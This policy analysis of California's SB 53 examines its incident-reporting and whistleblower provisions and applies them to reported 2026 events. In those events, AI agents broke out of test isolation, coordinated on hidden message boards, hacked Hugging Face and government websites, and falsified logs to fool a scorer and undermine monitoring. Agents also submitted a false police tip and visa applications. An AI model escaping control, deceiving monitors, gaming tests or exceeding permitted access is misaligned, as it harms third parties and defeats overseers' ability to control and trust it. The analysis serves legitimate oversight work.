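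The statute does not define "discover", and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies' lawyers to adopt their own definition. Suppose an engineer notices on March 10 that a model has been hiding its actions, and the safety team concludes on April 2 that this behavior materially increased catastrophic risk. The report could be due on March 25 or April 17, depending on which event counts as discovery.

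The report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause or what it has changed since. It may file an amended report if it learns more. Wei and Heim suggested a quick notice followed by a fuller account, but SB 53 requires only the quick notice. The law also provides no safe harbor for companies that report.

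Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, through the same confidential online portal that developers use. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the portal. Cal OES must review developers' reports but need not review the public's. This route could suit a contractor or an outside researcher who has seen something go wrong, but SB 53 does not protect them if the developer finds out and ends their contract.

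For lawmakers who want to know about unreleased models, the most valuable filings may be risk summaries, which are required even when no incident has occurred. Large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public. The final text keeps them confidential and requires Cal OES to limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

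### From Cal OES to the Legislature

SB 53 creates several streams of information, which reach lawmakers to very different degrees.

| Document | Who sends it | Who receives it | Does it reach the Legislature? | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident report | Frontier developer or member of the public | Cal OES | Only if Cal OES or the Attorney General passes it on | No, exempt from records requests |
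| Summary of risk from internal use | Large frontier developer | Cal OES | SB 53 sets out no route | No, exempt from records requests |
| Covered employee's report to the state | Employee | Attorney General | Only if Cal OES or the Attorney General passes it on | No, exempt from records requests |
| Annual summary of incidents, from 2027 | Cal OES | Legislature and Governor | Yes | SB 53 does not exempt it |
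| Annual summary of employees' reports, from 2027 | Attorney General | Legislature and Governor | Yes | SB 53 does not exempt it |
| Framework and transparency reports | Developer | Everyone | Yes | Yes, with redactions |

SB 53 allows but does not require Cal OES and the Attorney General to share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before sharing a report, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, and after weighing those risks they may lawfully keep it to themselves. CalMatters (2025) wrote that legislators and the governor would receive the reports, possibly with redactions, instead of the public, but the statute does not guarantee this.

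The provision on passing reports along does not mention the summaries of risk from internal use. The Legislature required developers to send the state regular information about their unreleased models but did not give itself a way to see it. The law does not expressly prohibit sharing the summaries, so Cal OES might decide that a committee chair has a need to know, but a cautious official would have little reason to share them.

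Suppose a developer discovers on February 1, 2027, that a model has deceived its monitors. The developer reports the incident by February 16, and Cal OES reviews the report. If Cal OES shares it, a legislator could read what happened, when, why it qualified, and whether the model was in internal use. Otherwise, she will probably first encounter the incident in the annual summary of early 2028, as part of an anonymized total. She could not tell from that total which company was involved, whether the same model had been involved in other incidents, or whether the developer had fixed the problem.

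The small number of covered companies makes this worse. If Cal OES described an incident in any detail, people in the industry could often guess the developer, so the agency would have to leave out much of what makes a report useful. A summary that shows no incidents will also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing went wrong, that companies failed to report, or that agents escaped several times without injuring anyone.

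California could stop receiving incident reports. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards. Developers can then follow it instead of the state's reporting rules, even if it doesn't require them to report to California. This would spare companies duplicate paperwork, but state legislators would depend on a federal agency for information about incidents.

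Only the Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for failing to report an incident, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private parties cannot sue over a failure to report, though employees can sue over retaliation. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The fine alone would not persuade a determined executive to report an embarrassing incident, but the chance that an employee will reveal it might.

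### Two tiers of employee protection

California already had a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. SB 53 leaves that statute in place and creates new violations for employees to report. Any employee of a frontier developer, even one who does not work on safety, is now protected when telling the authorities that the company concealed a critical safety incident or made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Employees of large frontier developers are also protected when they report that the company did not follow its own framework. The Institute for Law & AI considers this expanded protection the main success of SB 53.

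Employees may take such a report to any government or law enforcement agency, to a manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate. They may also give information to a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry. A legislative committee holding a hearing on AI would presumably qualify, which would let legislators hear about violations directly from employees.

For warnings about dangers that break no law, SB 53 protects only *covered employees*, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." A covered employee can report that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced that the law protects whistleblowers who disclose "significant health and safety risks", which makes the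 protection sound much broader than it is.

It isn't clear how many people are covered employees. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety probably are, but that a court could limit the term to the team that handles catastrophic risk. A difference between two parts of the statute favors the broader reading. SB 53's reporting rules count the theft of model weights as an incident only if it causes death or injury, while its employee provisions also count a theft that causes property loss. An information security engineer who guards the weights can therefore argue that she is responsible for the risk of a critical safety incident, even if her employer would not have to report a theft that caused only property loss.

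SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate it. It does not extend this protection to reports made to journalists, state legislators, or Cal OES, which receives the companies' own reports. The law does not define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the term includes members of Congress. The federal bill would expressly protect disclosures to them. A California legislator will hear about a catastrophic but lawful risk only if the Attorney General or Cal OES passes the report on, or if the employee speaks out without SB 53's protection.

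As under the federal bill, neither tier requires the employee to be right. *Reasonable cause to believe* means she knows facts that could lead a reasonable person in her position to the same conclusion. Test results in which a model gave workable steps for making a nerve agent would probably meet this standard, but a rumor about them probably would not.

### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the concerns and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. Directors would then find it hard to claim that they were unaware of a reported danger.

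An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, a higher standard. The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone could use the channel as the law intends and still have no claim under this part of the law if the company identified and fired them. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from looking for the author of an anonymous report. If only a dozen employees work on biological risk, the subject of the report might be enough to identify the author.

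Covered employees can report outside the company through the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, existing law requires officials to keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during their initial review. The Institute for Law & AI therefore slightly overstates the problem when it criticizes the external channels for having no confidentiality requirements. Employees have less assurance of confidentiality after the initial review, when the report may go to other agencies.

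Employees who suffer retaliation can sue. As under the federal bill, once the employee shows that her disclosure contributed to the company's action against her, most of the burden of proof falls on the company. Courts can award attorney's fees. They can also issue an injunction before the case is decided, for example to keep her in her job, and the company can't suspend it by appealing. In deciding whether to issue one, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from speaking up.

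SB 53 also forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not lawfully stop a covered employee from going to the Attorney General. But like the federal bill, SB 53 does not protect public warnings, even when the danger is imminent.

### A risk of 49 deaths

The Institute for Law & AI uses a risk of 49 deaths to show how high the threshold is. Suppose an engineer tests whether a large developer's models help with chemical weapons, and concludes that a new model could help someone kill 49 people in an attack. Her managers ignore her, so she tells the Attorney General, and the company fires her. She is a covered employee on any reading of the term, but SB 53 does not protect her warning, however likely the attack, because a catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 people.

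The statute counts serious injuries together with deaths. If the engineer expected 49 deaths and two serious injuries, the total would be 51 people and her warning would meet the threshold. An attack that killed 49 people would almost always injure others, so few real cases will depend on the exact number. The bigger problem is that she has to estimate the toll at all. Nobody can predict the toll of a novel attack to within a few people, and she would need some confidence in her figure before she risked her job on it. If the case went to court, the company's lawyers could question every assumption behind her estimate. New York's whistleblower law, as the institute describes it, protects warnings of significant harm to a single person.

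Her best option may be to look for a commitment the developer has broken. If the developer's framework requires an outside test for chemical weapons risk before each release, and the developer skipped the test, it violated SB 53. She could report that without estimating any deaths, and so could a colleague in marketing who found out about it. She would not have this option if the framework said nothing about outside tests. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the bill sets no particular standards for what a framework contains, so employees have fewer violations to report if their developer writes a vague one.

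Other serious dangers fall outside the definition altogether. A model might contribute to hundreds of deaths at different times and places, with no single incident large enough to count. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that the risk of a criminal gang directing a model to attack a power grid would not qualify either, no matter how many people it threatened, because humans would be in charge of the attack.

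### Was the narrow scope justified?

Supporters of the final law can reasonably defend these limits. Warning about a lawful activity requires more judgment than reporting a missed deadline, and safety staff are better placed than most of their colleagues to give such a warning. The Institute for Law & AI concedes that restricting who can report catastrophic risks should produce better-informed reports. A high threshold also saves the Attorney General from sorting through disputes about ordinary product defects. The Legislature wrote in the bill's findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier and that their models might need additional legislation later.

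The narrowing also had a political purpose. The Senate had approved an earlier version of the bill 37 to 0, but Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and the bill's drafters had good reason to fear another veto. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the changes removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress, a tech industry association, still opposed it on the grounds that it would make developers prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025).

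That argument has been weaker since AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in 2026. It was also an odd objection to the whistleblower provisions, which don't require developers to prepare for any particular risk and place little burden on them unless they retaliate.

The exclusion of contractors is the hardest limit to defend. Developers often hire contractors to attack models to find weaknesses and to run safety evaluations, so the argument that protection should go to the people with expertise applies to them too. The contractor in the earlier example, who tested models for biological weapons risk, would have no protection under SB 53 unless she persuaded a court that she was an employee. The Institute for Law & AI thinks people who work full-time for one company on long contracts might be able to argue that they are employees. SB 53 does not protect outside organizations that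 evaluate models.

The penalties for retaliation are also weak. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation of its whistleblower law, compared with $1 million for breaches of SB 53's other duties. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat because she can recover damages, but it leaves most of the enforcement to someone who has just lost her income.

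Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. "Illusion" is too strong a word for the law as a whole, because every employee of a frontier developer gained new protection in 2026 for reporting violations. The word better describes the situation of an engineer whose employer is about to release something dangerous while following its own rules.

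### Trust, verification and the laws of 2026

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 and similar laws, with Scott Singer as lead writer. *Trust but Verify* starts from the dilemma that lawmakers who act before they have enough evidence may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, since they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose information that government bodies can use to check their claims.

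Incident reports help the state check whether a developer's safety framework works as described. If the framework describes monitoring that catches deceptive models, and the developer then reports a model that deceived it for a month, the state learns that the monitoring doesn't work as described. But Cal OES depends on the developer for the report. SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a company's records, and the Institute for Law & AI adds that it has no clear power to make a company change its behavior. As enacted, SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report, and employees are the state's best chance of finding out what a company has left out.

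Ziosi and her co-authors accept that SB 53 is only a first step. They want California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and they identify several choices that will shape the system for years, including which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort reports. Their support for the general approach is not independent evidence that it works, because Singer and two of his co-authors also helped write the California report that proposed it. But their advice on sorting reports may influence what the state does, because one of the writers, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES.

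The law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, predicted in February 2026 that audit requirements could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Newsom laid part of the groundwork in September 2026 by signing two bills. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations to assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence. State officials must publish the criteria for the verification organizations by May 1, 2027, and complete key work on the registry by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

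An auditor with access to a developer's logs might find an incident that the company had missed or concealed, but frontier developers do not yet have to admit auditors. On September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to study whether the law should require outside verification of safety filings and reporting of "a range of loss-of-control incidents", as quoted by CalMatters. OpenAI had already called for amendments to SB 53 in August, and the state has since sued the company over the Hugging Face attack, according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026).

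The agencies' recommendations came out on November 18. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes proposals for wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development, and state authority to order an emergency shutdown. Of these, mandatory testing would most reduce SB 53's dependence on what companies choose to reveal. Wider reporting would produce more reports of near misses, but legislators would see little of the added detail unless they also changed the rules on what Cal OES passes on to them.

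None of this was law by early December 2026. Bills from the previous session expired on November 30, and the new Legislature was due to meet briefly on December 7 and then recess until January 4. Chris Micheli, an expert on the Legislature, told KALW that a special session before then was unlikely (*Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability*, 2026). Newsom said on December 1 that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that he would issue an order the following week so agencies could prepare for them. His successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office on January 4 and has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026).

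## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the reporting threshold

SB 53 had been in force for about six months when AI agents attacked an outside company without anyone telling them to. The law's supporters had worried about roughly this kind of event, but the reporting duty they had won did not apply to it.

In early July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which plan and act over many steps, and switched off some safeguards to see their full capability. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,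 reasoning and collaboration*, their report for the research organizations METR and Redwood Research. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not planned to release.

The attack began on July 11, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13. It announced the breach on July 16 in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an intruder that had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had worked out that an autonomous AI system was responsible but did not know whose model it was. Hugging Face also reported the breach to law enforcement.

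OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, an internal monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on July 21, eight days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity internally but gave no date for the discovery.

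Fuller accounts came out over the following weeks. Hugging Face published a technical post-mortem on July 29, and OpenAI staff described earlier misbehavior at a security conference on August 5. On August 26 OpenAI released a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood released their own. OpenAI now traced the behavior to May, more than two months before the breach, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported.

### Four definitions, one incident

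SB 53 requires a report only if an event involves a frontier model and fits one of the law's four definitions of a critical safety incident. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's released models, so the research model probably passes the law's computing threshold for frontier models.

The breach does not fit the category for model weights, which requires an injury. No account of the breach mentions one, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its platform.

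In the breach, an AI system evaded its developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The law's definition of catastrophic risk lists both, but the breach fell far short of the definition's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed only five datasets of customer content, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

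OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, and without the injury requirement it would almost certainly have had to report the breach. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* identifies that requirement as a late amendment.

That leaves deception, the only category that requires no harm.

On August 10 Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division at Cal OES, told a joint Assembly hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The subject came up when Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state's portal had received any reports, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the hearing. Snow said Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but he gave no number.

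Bauer-Kahan then described the threshold using the figures for a catastrophic risk, although a loss of control meets the threshold if it injures even one person. Neither of them mentioned the deception clause in that exchange, so it is unclear whether Cal OES had considered it.

### The deception clause and its exception

On one unofficial reading of the clause, a developer must report when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

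The agents certainly engaged in deception. Wijk and colleagues found that they had worked extensively on falsifying or deleting the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to read those records. OpenAI's staff would use the same records to find out what an agent had done, so falsifying them also undermines monitoring. This holds even if, as OpenAI could argue, a scorer is neither a control nor a form of monitoring.

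The exception for evaluations is harder to apply. SB 53 exempts only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer. OpenAI was testing hacking, and it had instructed each agent to use only one specified flaw in its target. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the news site Mission Local, describes the exception more broadly, with SB 53 covering incidents that happen outside an evaluation. Under that description, the breach would be exempt.

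OpenAI's best reply would be that it had removed safeguards to see how far its models would go in breaking into software, so getting around controls was part of the test. But this reply would let a developer excuse almost any misconduct by describing the test broadly enough. It also doesn't cover the unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using in training since May, because training is not an evaluation.

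The requirement of a higher catastrophic risk gives OpenAI a stronger defense. Under the clause, the *deception* itself must demonstrate the higher risk. Hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on a company, and the next target could be a hospital. But OpenAI could argue that the alarming evidence was the attack, and that a few falsified records showed little about the chance of a catastrophe. The exception for evaluations probably does not excuse OpenAI. This condition might, although a cautious company would have filed a report anyway.

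The state would have learned little from a report on the breach. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, its report was due on August 4, two weeks after it had disclosed the breach publicly. Reports on incidents in May and June would have been more useful. Snow testified that OpenAI had detected similar misbehavior in the weeks before the attack. If OpenAI had been required to report something it noticed on June 10, for example, Cal OES would have known by June 25, 16 days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

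### What OpenAI's outside investigators agreed not to examine

The METR and Redwood investigation is the best independent account of the breach, but OpenAI set much of its scope. Three investigators spent six days on the company's premises and reviewed about 1,300 agent transcripts. They agreed to answer seven questions about which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what happened in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they concealed their actions or collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed.

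OpenAI limited the inquiry to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts were from July 7 or later. That period excluded the misbehavior in training since May and the days after July 13, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far the security compromise went, or how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem.

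OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators report that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 in free credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyze the transcripts. Sol had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. They also acknowledge that, while editing the report, they considered whether they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. Investigators with legal power to demand records would not have that concern, because they would not need an invitation.

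OpenAI said in July that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues later corrected this account. They found that the agents could already produce answers and attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. A lawmaker who relied on the July statement would have missed how much of the agents' effort went into deception.

Lawmakers still rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of what it knew and when. In its report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the report as showing that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. That phrase could describe two different failures. If nobody noticed the signs, a legislature might require better monitoring. If a researcher noticed them and a manager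 let the tests continue, the remedy might be a duty to stop testing, along with protection for the researcher. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the outside report barely discussed OpenAI's organizational failures.

METR has called for independent investigations that would trace misbehavior to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

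### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

Members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail" by September 9, according to Mission Local. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and had served OpenAI with a subpoena by October 1. The California Department of Justice's announcement of the subpoena, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), also invited anyone who knew of similar incidents to contact his office. According to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry, and a coalition of 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's has asked OpenAI for information about the hack.

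Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has found.

The most useful detail for lawmakers is the complaint's allegation, according to IBTimes UK, that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had told investigators of more than 80. If the figures are right, the public had heard of only about a third of the incidents. These were not all successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

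The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants and a court order to fix the problem. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing what its agents did, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). The court order matters more than the money, as does discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which Bonta could obtain the internal messages that METR and Redwood did not examine. Legislators might wait years to see those messages.

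### How the other test incidents came to light

Hugging Face's disclosure led to others. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August 10 hearing that the company had reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs because of the OpenAI incident. It found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organizations. She said that an outside evaluator had left internet access open by mistake, so the models had not broken out of the test environment, and that the organizations had names similar to those in the test.

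Meta has also publicized incidents. AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*, a wire report, says that Google's models also entered other companies' systems during tests, but does not say who revealed this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, published a report, cited by Wijk and colleagues, on unsanctioned behavior by agents in its cyber tests. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that OpenAI's later review found unexpected activity on websites of the SEC and the Census Bureau.

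| Incident | How it became public | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | Victim, then the developer | Hugging Face, OpenAI |
| Anthropic models enter three organizations' systems | Developer's own disclosure | CalMatters |
| Meta agents gain unauthorized access to outside systems | Developer's own disclosure | Mission Local |
| Google models enter other companies' systems | Not stated | AWP |
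| Agents act without authorization in UK AI Security Institute tests | Government evaluator | Wijk and colleagues |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | Press investigation by Reuters | Mission Local |
| OpenAI agents act unexpectedly on SEC and Census Bureau websites | Developer's own disclosure | CBS News |

No mandatory report or whistleblower is known to have revealed the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta incidents. Snow told the hearing that the state had learned of them through voluntary public disclosure. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but the public heard of it from the victim. An insider may have told Bonta or a committee in confidence, but a tally of public disclosures would not include that.

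Relying on victims to detect intrusions is risky because most are less capable than Hugging Face. It is an AI company, and it used AI tools to spot the intrusion and reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. A small town's water district might never have noticed a similar intrusion, and Anthropic might then have had no reason to review its logs.

### Which of GovAI's proposals would have changed the outcome?

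On September 18, 2026, GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI governance, published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara. The brief makes seven recommendations and addresses both American state laws and the EU's rules. The comments below apply each recommendation to the Hugging Face breach.

1. **Make near misses reportable.** This would have made the biggest difference, because the state could have heard about the misbehavior of May and June before the attack. It would have worked only if OpenAI's staff had recognized what they were seeing.
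2. **Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.** OpenAI could not have relied on the exception for evaluations. The change would have achieved little alone, since SB 53 would still have required an injury for loss of control.
3. **Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses.** The breach would have happened anyway, but the investigators might have been able to examine May, the company's safeguards and its response.
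4. **Require more reliable ways to trace agents to their developer.** Hugging Face could have called OpenAI days earlier, while agents were still compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure. An agent that has escaped might also hide its origin, so this could fail when it matters most.
5. **Specify which data developers must keep.** METR and Redwood had to estimate when individual actions took place, and most of their transcripts had small gaps. Better records would have made their work faster and more certain.
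6. **Pilot safe harbors for early, candid reports.** This would probably have changed nothing about the breach itself, which Hugging Face had already revealed. It might have brought out some of the incidents that OpenAI is said to have disclosed only to investigators.
7. **Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons.** According to the state's complaint, another agent escaped during a training run on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened security. OpenAI detected it within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours. An agency that checked the fixes might have found that weakness first.

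Only near-miss reporting and, less certainly, tracing would have had a good chance of limiting the damage in July. Most of the other measures would have improved what lawmakers learned afterward. The measures under the seven headings would still not require a report to Cal OES to reach the Legislature, so lawmakers would have to fix that as well.

### Would broader triggers flood the agencies?

A Cal OES spokesperson defended the narrow trigger to Mission Local, saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The concern is reasonable, because if every blocked attempt to leave a sandbox required a report, an agency could receive thousands of notices and overlook a serious one. Infobae reported that by the end of September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents and was reviewing about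 50 petabytes of data.

The number of serious incidents looks manageable, though. Eighty reports from one developer would be few compared with the nearly 25,000 tips the SEC received in a year. Understanding the incidents would take more work. Three specialists with heavy AI assistance spent six days on premises investigating a single attack and still had unanswered questions. Cal OES would need people who could do that kind of analysis, or the money to hire them.

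A legislature can also set different rules for different events. California could require prompt notice whenever an agent enters an outsider's systems without permission, even if no one is hurt. That rule would have covered the breaches at Hugging Face and at the three organizations that Anthropic's models entered, and a company could apply it without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. A second rule could require a quarterly summary of escapes that stayed inside a developer's own network, with immediate notice when agents deceive their monitors or gain administrator access. The second rule might have given the state a warning in June.

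## Late notice to public bodies: Medicare, Philadelphia police and the State Department

On June 18, 2026, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, an unreleased OpenAI model got into non-public files on an Australian government website. OpenAI did not tell the government until September 10. That summer, Anthropic models also sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip and filed visa applications on a live State Department website. Anthropic did not tell either agency until October.

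The delay in such cases has three parts: the time a developer takes to detect the incident, the time it then takes to notify the affected body, and the time before the public learns of it. A rule that shortens one part may not shorten the others.

### The Medicare statistics portal

The Australian website publishes aggregate statistics on Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which quotes much of the company's statement, OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI wanted the model to use published figures, but when the model had trouble finding them, it broke into the non-public part of the service. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own.

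OpenAI was running the model without all the safeguards it uses in its public products. The company says it has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records. Australian officials said the portal is separate from the systems that handle individual claims, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

OpenAI found the intrusion in mid-August, while reviewing old training and test activity because of the Hugging Face breach. On September 10 it emailed a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident on September 24. Four days later, OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted it should have responded better.

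The same review found activity at three other Australian bodies, though it is much less obvious that a law should make companies report all of it. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model sent requests through a public mapping tool and received configuration data and operational logs. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get around access controls, and the material they did download appears to have been public.

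The last of these is at most a near miss. In the Victorian case, OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the information should have been accessible, because that depends on the agency's policy. A developer in this position might have to contact the agency to find out whether there is an incident to report.

### The Philadelphia police tip

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect, as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators.

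Anthropic says Haiku was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes this account. Anthropic thinks Haiku was producing sample content rather than trying to mislead anyone. That may well be right, but a detective who received the tip could not have known that.

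Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28 and told the police on October 7. It stopped the automated test and added a validation step to future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). Anthropic and the police both made the incident public on October 9. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" it unacceptable, though the delay was closer to three months.

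### The visa applications

The State Department said that an Anthropic testing model had submitted one nonimmigrant visa application in May and 19 in August through a public form on the department's website. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), Anthropic told the department on October 8. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. The episode led the White House to tell AI companies that they must disclose such incidents.

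The exact days are not public, and sources disagree on the year. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the batch of 19 to August 2025. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts all 20 in 2026, with the single application first. Hoefer also lists May before August, so 2026 is more likely.

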